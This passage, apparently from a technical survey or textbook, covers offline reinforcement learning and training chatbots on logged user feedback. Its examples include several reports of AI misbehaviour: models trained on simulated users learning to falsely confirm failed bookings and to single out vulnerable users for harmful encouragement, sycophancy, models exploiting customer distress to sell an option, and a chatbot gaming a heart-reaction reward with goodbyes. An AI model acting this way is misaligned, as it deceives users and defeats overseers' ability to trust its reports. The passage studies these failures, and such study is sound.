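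Imitation is therefore hard to outperform. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends behavior cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If a more complex method cannot do better, the log may contain too little information, or the method may be fitting errors in its value estimates.

Still, the success of filtered cloning may not carry over to logs of people. A high score in a video game mostly reflects good play, but one customer's satisfaction is partly luck. In the example, imitating only the conversations of the 570 satisfied customers gives a policy with an average reward of 0.58, barely above the log's 0.57. The filter keeps 300 customers who got an immediate answer and only 70 who got the best treatment. Offline reinforcement learning reduces the effect of luck by averaging outcomes before it compares actions. It can also join a good opening from one conversation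 to a good ending from another, and Kostrikov and colleagues credit this ability for IQL's early success on mazes. *Expert or not?* (2025) notes that cloning can do poorly when a log mixes good and bad behaviour.

### Tuning without live trials

The example's outcome depended on $\alpha$, $\tau$ and $\beta$, and real algorithms have more such settings, called hyperparameters. Held-out data cannot directly show which setting is best, because the log does not contain a new policy's true value. Fujimoto and Gu point out that testing each setting live contradicts the purpose of offline learning. Jackson and colleagues found that many published results rely on live testing anyway, often without reporting how many trials it took.

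The choice of settings has a large effect on performance. Omi and colleagues scored policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the average return in the log. Across 25 environments and six algorithms, policies trained with a standard library's default settings scored 0.47. Defaults taken from the best settings on other tasks raised the score to 0.70, and full tuning on the task itself raised it to 0.93, so the typical tuned policy still did slightly worse than the log's average. Full tuning tried 200 settings for each algorithm and data set and used 100 simulated episodes to score each policy. On a real service, that would mean 20,000 interactions with people under untested policies. Most of the improvement on the robot and maze tasks came within 25 to 50 settings, which would still require 2,500 to 5,000 interactions.

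Short live trials can also mislead. Jackson and colleagues found policies that performed poorly on average but occasionally had an excellent episode. When they simulated trying each candidate policy once, the chance of choosing one of these policies rose with the number of candidates. Fujimoto and Gu found a related instability in all the offline methods they examined, including their own. A trained policy's results varied widely from one episode to the next and depended on exactly when training stopped.

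The alternative is to choose settings by off-policy evaluation. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) does this for policies that decide how long buses should wait at stops, after finding that some settings produced nothing useful from the historical data. According to Omi and colleagues, earlier work by Paine and colleagues found that fitted Q evaluation could often rank trained policies correctly. But fitted Q evaluation has its own hyperparameters. If its network made the same false prediction for closing tickets, it would give the worst policy in the example a value of 0.9. The highest of many estimates is also likely to be too high, because of the winner's curse.

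*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a different offline score, which had a strong and statistically significant correlation with true performance on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. Of the ten tasks that allowed a comparison, this score succeeded on six, fitted Q evaluation on four, and importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator on one each. Offline tuning is therefore possible on some tasks, but we cannot tell from the log which ones they are.

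### When the environment is a person

All these benchmarks use simulators. In Jackson and colleagues' tests, the recorded state is the complete state. In Omi and colleagues' study, the human data come from people operating machines, so people are the logging policy rather than the environment. Jin and colleagues' guarantee likewise assumes the Markov property, which can fail when the log omits a person's memory, mood or reasons for asking.

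All three families of methods can fail when the log omits a relevant fact. Suppose staff handled the tickets in the example's last state and closed 40 of the 400, all for customers who had said by phone that the problem was gone. Of these customers, 36 were satisfied. The log omits the phone calls, so closing has a 90% success rate in the data. BCQ permits closing and closes every ticket that reaches this state. CQL with $\alpha=0.05$ does the same, and IQL with $\beta=10$ raises the share of closed tickets from 10% to 86%. If closing satisfies only 10% of the other customers, closing every ticket satisfies 18% of customers overall. Cloning does less damage because it closes only 10% of tickets, but it picks them at random.

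Pessimism does not solve this problem, because its penalties depend on the number of records. With 4,000 closed tickets instead of 40, the penalty would be a tenth as large and the bias would be the same. Recording the phone calls would remove the bias, but each added fact divides the log into more states with fewer records in each, so the penalties grow.

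## Reading user satisfaction from logged conversations

In the worked examples so far, the log recorded whether each customer was satisfied. A real chat log contains messages, clicks and times, so an analyst has to choose which of these to count as the reward. Some users give explicit ratings. The rest of the evidence is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that the analyst interprets as a judgement.

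### Signals in a chat log

| Signal | What it measures | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Approval at that moment | People willing to stop and press a button |
| Emoji reaction, such as the Love reactions Meta has used in training | A feeling about a message | People who are used to reacting to messages |
| Copying | A use for the text elsewhere | People whose task needs the text, rarely those who are just chatting |
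| Rephrasing | A gap between the reply and what the person wanted | People who still hope for a better answer |
| Correction | A fault the person noticed | People who know enough to notice it |
| Leaving | The end of the conversation, whether the person succeeded or gave up | Everyone, sooner or later |
| Returning | A new need, plus habit, trust or the lack of an alternative | People who did not give up on the service |

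Users rarely rate an assistant's responses. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google rated only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns over nine weeks. A language model classified the tone of the developers' follow-up messages as negative in about 7% of turns and positive in about 1%. Two researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the labels were right for 85% of the negative messages and 69% of the positive ones. The classifier had at first misclassified many pasted error messages as complaints, so the researchers added a step to remove them.

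A developer's average tone in one four-week period was only weakly correlated with whether they used the assistant in the next. The correlation was 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation. The study excluded anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, which removed most of the people who tried the assistant and quickly gave up.

Many dissatisfied users do not complain in words. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction from the user's next message in 107 ChatGPT conversations whose users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The best method scored 33% on their measure of precision, compared with 17.8% for random guessing. GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, scored about 26% from the message alone but about 20% when it was also given the reply. In one example, it misclassified a change of topic as dissatisfaction.

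### Silence and selection

In about a third of the Google conversations, the developer sent one message and left. Some developers had presumably solved their problem and others had given up, but the log looks the same in both cases. Treating leaving without a reply as disapproval would penalise replies that worked the first time.

Satisfaction estimates based only on people who respond can be biased. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% on live services, with some topics attracting 10 to 30 times as much feedback as others. Its simulations assume that dissatisfied users are up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

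Suppose the help assistant sends 100,000 replies and satisfies 60% of customers. If 0.5% of satisfied customers and 5% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the company gets 300 thumbs up and 2,000 thumbs down, an approval rate of 13%. Now suppose the assistant ends its replies with a cheerful request for a rating, and this doubles the response rate of satisfied customers only. Approval rises to 23%, although nobody is more satisfied.

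The distortion here occurs within a single topic, so weighting each topic by its share of all conversations would not correct it. That weighting corrects for topics that attract unusually many ratings. Inverse propensity scoring would need each person's probability of leaving a rating, which no software recorded because people decided for themselves whether to leave one.

### ImplicitRM

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to estimate those probabilities together with the users' preferences. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains a reward model on actions such as copying. It assumes that a user copies a reply only if the user both likes it and is "active", meaning someone who would copy a reply they liked. This gives four groups:

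| Group | Likes the reply | Would copy a liked reply | Copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

The log identifies only the first group. To divide the uncopied replies among the other three, ImplicitRM trains two models. One estimates the probability $\hat q$ that the user likes a reply, and the other estimates the probability $\hat c$ that the user is active. Apart from a small constant that stabilises the calculation, the probability that the user liked an uncopied reply is then

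$$g=\frac{\hat q\,(1-\hat c)}{1-\hat q\,\hat c}.$$

For a factual answer with $\hat q=0.6$ and $\hat c=0.5$, $g$ is 0.43, so the user not copying the reply is evidence against it. For small talk with the same $\hat q$ but $\hat c=0.05$, $g$ is 0.59, so not copying is almost no evidence against the reply.

Training aims to make the logged pattern of copying as likely as possible. A copied reply contributes $\log(\hat q\hat c)$ to the log-likelihood and an uncopied one contributes $\log(1-\hat q\hat c)$. ImplicitRM maximises a lower bound on the total, which splits into a separate objective for each model. The reward model maximises

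$$\frac1N\sum_i\Big[g_i\log\hat q(X_i)+(1-g_i)\log\big(1-\hat q(X_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $X_i$ is a prompt with its reply and $g_i=1$ for copied replies. The other model has a matching objective based on the probability that the user was active. Each round recalculates the group probabilities from the current models, holds them fixed and updates both models.

The word "unbiased" in the title depends on a strong condition: Wang and colleagues prove that the reward model's objective is correct on average if the group probabilities are correct. But the likelihood contains only the product $\hat q\hat c$. If users copy 30% of a certain kind of reply, two explanations fit the log equally well: they like 60% and copy half of those, or they like 30% and copy all of those. Training that starts from either answer stays there, however long the log is. Exchanging the two models' estimates does not change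 the likelihood either. The analyst needs other evidence, such as explicit ratings for some of the replies, to separate liking from copying.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of explicitly rated replies, from which they simulated copying. The table shows how much of the variation in the true preferences each reward model explained ($R^2$):

| Data set | Silence treated as dislike | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
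|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from not counting silence as dislike, which several earlier methods also avoid. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the simplest approach was about 0.65 when users acted on 10% of the replies they liked, and 0.10 when they acted on 90%. A chatbot trained for safety with ImplicitRM as its reward model scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 0.91 for the best alternative and 0.84 when silence counted as dislike.

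In the simulation, the chance that a user acted depended on their true preference, so it is weak evidence about logs where that chance depends on the kind of conversation, as in the researchers' example of factual answers and small talk. The method also assumes that every copy signals approval, but people sometimes copy a reply by mistake or to show a colleague what is wrong with it.

### Feedback in WildChat and LMSYS

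Written feedback is more detailed than a copy or a rating because it often explains what was wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied this feedback in two public logs, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS users were mainly comparing chatbots.

The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback appeared in 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat and 43 of 74 in LMSYS, and in nearly all messages from the fifth onwards. Most of it was negative, such as a rephrased request or a correction. Feedback is probably less common in typical conversations, because the LMSYS sample came from earlier work that had selected conversations containing feedback.

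Praise was an unreliable sign of quality. In both logs, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In many praised LMSYS exchanges, users were trying to get the chatbot to break its safety rules and encouraged it when it complied. In WildChat, by contrast, the requests that led to praise were clearer and more demanding than average.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. One used KTO, a method that makes praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. The others imitated new answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, which in one version also saw the user's complaint. These are the results with WildChat data on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, a set of longer and more complex ones:

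| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and criticism | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that used the criticism | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

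Using the criticism helped on the short questions and hurt on the complex ones. With LMSYS data, it also lowered both models' WildBench scores, while on MT-Bench it helped Vicuna slightly and made no difference to Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. The feedback labels were also poor, since the software that identified feedback for training detected only 36% of the feedback in the hand-labelled conversations.

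Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such studies undervalue feedback because automated judges miss the improvement. On real conversations, a large model's revisions resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time when the model was given the complaint and 70% when it was not. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, a judge model that was not given the complaint preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

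This could explain another of Liu and colleagues' results. On LMSYS, a reward model scored the answers that used the criticism higher in 19% of comparisons when it was given only the original request, and in 48% when it was also given the criticism. This explanation accounts less well for the benchmark scores, which came from new questions that no user had complained about. The evidence from real conversations is also uncertain, because human and automated judgments of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also removed about half of the feedback, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, because they judged it too personal to apply to other users.

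### When a signal rewards the wrong thing

Common signals can favour worse replies. In the Google logs, conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones. Treating long conversations as a sign of engagement would therefore reward failures. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tests mouse movement and eye tracking as feedback on chatbot replies and finds that reply length strongly influences both. A reward based on them could favour long replies for their length alone.

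Corrections can also fall without any drop in errors. Suppose 100 replies contain errors and customers notice and correct 40 of them. If a more confident style leads customers to notice and correct only 10, corrections fall by three quarters while the number of errors stays the same.

Better estimation cannot fix this. Suppose the help assistant also books tickets, and its booking software sometimes fails. When it does, the assistant randomly either admits the failure or falsely confirms the booking. Customers, who cannot see the failure, approve of 20% of the admissions and 80% of the false confirmations. The log records the propensities, covers both responses and has no confounders, so inverse propensity scoring correctly estimates an 80% approval rate for a policy of always lying about failures. A million such conversations would make this estimate almost exact, but would contain no evidence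 about whether the responses customers approved of served their interests. The company would have to check its ticket records or ask customers again after they had tried to travel.

### Training on simulated users

Models can learn this kind of deception from feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs up and down from simulated users. Each round used new conversations between these users and the current model. Within a few rounds, the model learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded. In other settings, it agreed with extreme political views and encouraged drug use.

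In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Average approval across all users would hardly reveal this. If approval among the vulnerable 2% rose from 20% to 90%, overall approval would rise by 1.4 percentage points, which the company might mistake for a small improvement.

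The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

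The result shows that a model can learn during training to identify and exploit a vulnerable minority of users, if such a minority exists and rewards harm. The study could not measure how common such users are, because language models played all the users and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward harmful replies.

### Evidence from real people

Later experiments suggest that real people reward some replies that are bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about a personal conflict 0.38 points higher in quality than other replies. Sycophantic replies also raised their intention to use the AI again by 0.51 points and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 0.53 points. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, then withdrew it in 2025.

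*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested advisers instructed to manipulate people. In emotional scenarios, participants shifted towards harmful options in about 42% of cases, versus 13% with a neutral adviser. They still rated the manipulative advisers as helpful, according to a summary in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026).

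Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models a hidden goal of selling an option that the model would not otherwise have recommended. Fourteen promoted the option, and 12 used a customer's distress or lack of money to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies. The models were following an instruction, so the study does not show that feedback from real users would teach the same behaviour. It does suggest that filtering such behaviour out of training data would be hard. On a test where guessing would be right half the time, general-purpose models used as judges identified the exploitative replies with an average accuracy of at most 62%, while specially trained detectors reached 79%.

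The largest study of real ratings is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), which covers more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. All three kinds received thumbs up more often than the average conversation. Users chose whether to rate, and each saw only one version of the conversation, so the comparison cannot show that they would have rated a more careful reply lower. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such behaviour, so a reward model does not necessarily reproduce all the faults of raw ratings.

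Ratings reflected some harms. In conversations where people had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or judgements, approval was well below average, often because they already regretted what they had done. But approval was above average in conversations where people had adopted false beliefs, and most of them still held those beliefs when the conversation ended.

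## Training language models on logged conversations

The earlier ticket example had three states and a handful of actions. A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, so any log lacks almost every reply it could write. Developers can still use logged conversations in two ways. They can train a model directly on them by imitating, reweighting or correcting the recorded replies. Or they can fit a reward model to users' reactions, have the language model write new replies, and reinforce the ones that score highly.

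Distribution shift affects direct training on logged conversations and training with a reward model at different points. Direct training uses real user reactions, but to replies from an earlier model or a person. The new model makes different mistakes, and its replies lead to conversations that the log does not contain. Training with a reward model uses the new model's own replies, but no user has reacted to them, and the reward model's scores become less reliable as these replies move further from the logged ones.

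### Early offline methods for dialogue

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots by Q-learning on 14,232 logged pairs of messages and replies, with rewards computed from signs of approval in what people wrote back. To limit extrapolation error, they started from a model $p$ that had already learned ordinary language and changed the reward for each token $a$ to

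$$\frac{r}{c}+\log p(a\mid x)-\log\pi(a\mid x),$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the last two terms equal minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $p$. This measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. Without the penalty, the chatbot exploited the reward functions. With it, the chatbot drew more positive responses and higher quality ratings from new conversation partners than a leading offline method did.

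In 2022, ILQL extended implicit Q-learning to language models and added a conservative penalty on unseen tokens. It uses the learned values to adjust the probabilities of a model that imitates the log, so tokens that are very unlikely under that model remain unlikely.

Both methods need a numerical reward for the logged replies. Newer methods use language models' ability to read what the user wrote next.

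### Rewriting a reply after the user's follow-up

A user who asks for some statistics has described a better answer without writing it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found that about 27% of user messages in WildChat were new attempts at a request that included some feedback. Their method, RLHI (reinforcement learning from human interaction), turns these messages into training examples:

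1. A language model summarises each user's past conversations as a persona, a short description of what that person prefers.
2. Where a follow-up message asks for something better, the model rewrites the earlier reply accordingly.
3. A reward model scores both replies in light of the persona. The pair is kept only if the rewrite scores at least as high as the original and passes a further quality filter.
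4. The model trains on the remaining pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO).

For a context $x$, persona $u$, rewrite $y^+$ and original $y^-$, DPO maximises

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,u)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,u)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original. The benefit of widening the gap fades as the gap grows, and it fades sooner with a larger $\beta$, which therefore keeps the model closer to its starting point.

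A second version of RLHI does not need a follow-up message from the user. The model writes 64 replies to a logged request, a general-purpose reward model scores them given that user's persona, and DPO trains the model to favour the highest-scoring reply over the lowest. The log supplies the requests and personas, but it contains no user reactions to the replies in the training pairs.

The rewriting version has a less obvious mismatch. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, write new replies to fit them. The users' follow-ups still respond to ChatGPT's replies, which are no longer in the data. If ChatGPT left out statistics and Llama included them, a request to add statistics is poor feedback on Llama's reply.

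Jin and colleagues tested the trained models on held-out conversations from 100 users. The table shows how often an automated judge preferred each model's replies to ChatGPT's originals:

| Training | Fit to the user | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
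| Rewards that ignore the persona | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Rewards that use the persona | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Rewriting without users' feedback achieved 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained overall, so the feedback added about 6. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of general instructions, it added half a point. Without quality filtering, rewriting with feedback gained only 2.5 points overall on the users' conversations. The improvement therefore seems to come more from the reward model's selection of good text than from the feedback.

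Ten people also judged 50 replies each on behalf of other users, and preferred the two versions of RLHI to the untrained model in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. Jin and colleagues trained on fixed data and did not deploy the models, though they expect larger gains from a live system that keeps learning. Training on data from 1,268 users gave better results than training on an equally large set from ten users.

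### Distilling what the model would have said in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up without generating a rewrite. Their method compares two sets of probabilities from the same model, one computed with the original context $x$ and the other after adding the user's next message, $o$, to the prompt. For token $i$ of the reply $y$, the training signal is

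$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the reply up to that point. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive $A_i$ and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. This moves the model towards what it would have written had it seen the follow-up, a process called self-distillation.

In one of their examples, a user wants a plain yes or no to whether water is wet. The model replies with a full sentence beginning "YES," and the user complains. Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 without the complaint in the prompt and 0.1 with it. Then $A_i=\log(0.1/0.6)=-1.8$, and training makes the comma less likely. When the user's next message is about something else, the two probabilities are usually similar, so training has little effect.

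The method is designed for a model that learns from its own conversations, but the replies in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Correcting for this would require those models' token probabilities, which the log lacks, so Kleine Buening and colleagues average over the logged replies without reweighting them and acknowledge that this is biased. If the old model opened 90% of its replies with small talk and the new one does so 10% of the time, the correct weights would be 0.11 for replies with small talk and 9 for those without. Without these weights, most of the training would go toward correcting a fault the new model rarely has.

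The researchers trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that contain feedback. As a check, they also trained one model to imitate the logged replies. These are the scores before and after training on AlpacaEval 2.0, on IFEval (instructions that software can check) and on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard (mostly mathematics and coding):

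| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, hindsight | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, hindsight | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT, hindsight | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, hindsight | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 37.9 → 18.9 | 81.9 → 73.2 | 9.0 → 3.1 |

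Imitating the logged replies seriously hurt performance because they came from older models and were often worse than what Qwen3-4B could already write. Hindsight training mostly helped. Qwen3-4B gained 8 points, though this may be inflated because the researchers chose the learning rate on that model, and gains on other models were only a point or two. When trained on a random sample of WildChat instead of WildFeedback, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the hard prompts.

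Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue theoretically that the method implicitly maximises the user's satisfaction. They assume that a user's next message is more likely the more reward $r(x,y,o)$ it brings, and that the model updates on that message by Bayes' rule. The average signal for a whole reply is then $r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities of the possible messages add up to 1. But $Z$ depends on the reply. If one reply earns a fixed amount more reward than another whatever the user writes next, its $\log Z$ is higher by the same amount, so both replies get the same signal. Even under these assumptions, the method therefore rewards replies for changing what users write, which can differ from satisfying them.

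The same learning rule can also adapt a model to one person as they use it. In a test where a language model played a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. The researchers warn that the method cannot distinguish benign feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. For example, a request to leave out warnings gives as clear a training signal as a request to leave out small talk.

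### Learning what to ask from expert conversations

Some logs record experts at work, and their choices are worth learning from even without any reaction from the client. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, trained models on 1,600 conversations in which pharmacists questioned patients about their symptoms. Copying the next question would be too narrow, since two good pharmacists may ask the same things in a different order. Their method, Learn-to-Ask, uses the rest of each conversation as a guide:

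1. Cut the conversation at some turn. A language model reads what followed and lists the important facts that the pharmacist went on to collect.
2. If the list is empty, the right decision at that turn is to stop asking. Otherwise it is to continue.
3. The model in training sees only the conversation up to the cut. It writes several candidate replies, each with a question and a decision to continue or stop.
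4. A second language model grades each question: 1 if it targets a fact on the list, 0.5 if it is relevant but imprecise, and 0 if it is irrelevant.
5. Training makes candidates that score above the group's average more likely.

The score, apart from a term for format and length, is $R_s(1+\eta R_a)$, where $R_s$ is 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one, $R_a$ is the question's grade, and $\eta$ is a positive weight. This part of the score is therefore 0 if the model asks a good question when it should have stopped.

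On 400 held-out conversations, Qwen2.5-7B did as follows:

| Training | Questions that precisely hit a needed fact | Stopped when it should |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 16% |
| Imitating the pharmacist | 8% | 74% |
| DPO, with the pharmacist's reply preferred | 5% | 36% |
| Learn-to-Ask | 41% | 93% |

The comparison favours Learn-to-Ask because the measures match the training reward. The DPO baseline was also weak because the rejected replies were irrelevant and gave it little to learn from.

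The method never estimates the long-term value of an unlogged question, so its value estimates avoid extrapolation error. Wei and colleagues argue that this makes the method immune to such error, but its grader still has to score questions that nobody asked, which it does by comparing them with the pharmacist's list. If the pharmacist forgot to ask about allergies, a question about allergies scores badly. Wei and colleagues also note that their pharmacists tended to finish within three to five turns, and that the model learns to do the same. Distribution shift still occurs in live use, because the model's own earlier questions produce histories unlike the pharmacists'.

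Alibaba has deployed a larger model, trained in the same way on more than 100 times as much data, in an assistant that recommends over-the-counter medicines to thousands of users a day. In a four-week A/B test against the previous model, the larger model collected complete information in 93% of cases, and 88% of its questions were good, but the paper gives no matching figures for the previous model. The paper also reports that conversations with the assistant led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in a parallel service staffed by people. That comparison used historical data, so differences between the customers could explain part of the gap, and a purchase doesn't show that the medicine was the right one.

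### Meta's reward model for hearts

The most detailed public account of the second approach is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a chatbot to earn more Love reactions, the hearts that Meta AI users attach to about 0.1% of messages. They chose hearts over thumbs up or down because hearts correlated most strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week.

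They trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million logged replies, each with up to ten turns of history. Replies with hearts were the positive examples and made up a tenth of this set, about 100 times their natural share. All other replies were negative examples. Given one held-out reply with a heart and one without, P[Love] scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and it gave low scores to justified refusals, which users rarely like.

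P[Love] nevertheless predicted live results well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during A/B tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. None of the ten had been trained to raise the score, however, so this result is little evidence of how well the score would predict hearts for replies written to exploit it.

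The next step was to train against it. Starting from Llama 3 70B, the researchers repeatedly generated four replies to each prompt and trained on the best. They combined P[Love] with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and used a KL penalty to limit drift from the starting model. Three versions differed only in the weight on P[Love], and each answered at least a million live prompts:

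| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts, so the moderate version gained about 97 hearts and the aggressive version about 280. The 95% confidence intervals for the relative gains are 0.7% to 19% and 19% to 37%, respectively. These intervals assume that prompts are independent, although one person may send many. A standard error 8% larger would make the moderate version's gain statistically insignificant. The aggressive version's gain is robust, but that version also lost the most helpfulness, so the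 paper's claim of a 28% rise "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is overstated.

Users mostly saw a change in tone, with more cheerful replies that used more exclamation marks but were about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to bring conversations to a close. In one case, the aggressive version responded to a string of unintelligible messages by repeatedly saying goodbye.

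People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, and logged messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot had presumably said goodbye mainly to people who were already leaving, so P[Love] had few examples of a goodbye to someone who wanted to continue. Training then pushed the chatbot to say goodbye to such people. Farewells probably account for little of the gain in hearts, however. If the word itself doubled the chance of a heart, using it in an extra 2% of replies would raise hearts by about 2%, out of a total gain of 28%.

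### The KL penalty and the logging policy

The KL penalty does for language models what staying near the logging policy does in other offline methods. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A reply that the reference model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. Rare replies are less safe. Suppose the help assistant starts with 80% short replies, 19.9% long ones and 0.1% cheerful goodbyes. The reward model correctly predicts satisfaction of 50% for short replies and 70% for long ones, but it predicts 100% for goodbyes, which really satisfy nobody:

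| $\beta$ | Goodbyes | Predicted satisfaction | True satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 54% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 65% | 59% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 89% | 24% |

A moderate penalty lets the assistant benefit from what the reward model gets right. Halving the penalty lets one of the reward model's errors dominate the assistant's behavior, even as the predicted score keeps rising.

Direct training can lead to the same kind of policy. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train a model to reproduce each logged reply given the request and the feedback that followed. To get a good answer, the user then puts praise in the prompt as the expected feedback. They show that the ideal result is the KL-penalised policy with $\beta=1$ and the logarithm of the probability of praise as the reward. This policy is cautious and,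 in the help assistant's original log, would raise the share of long replies only from 20% to 26%.

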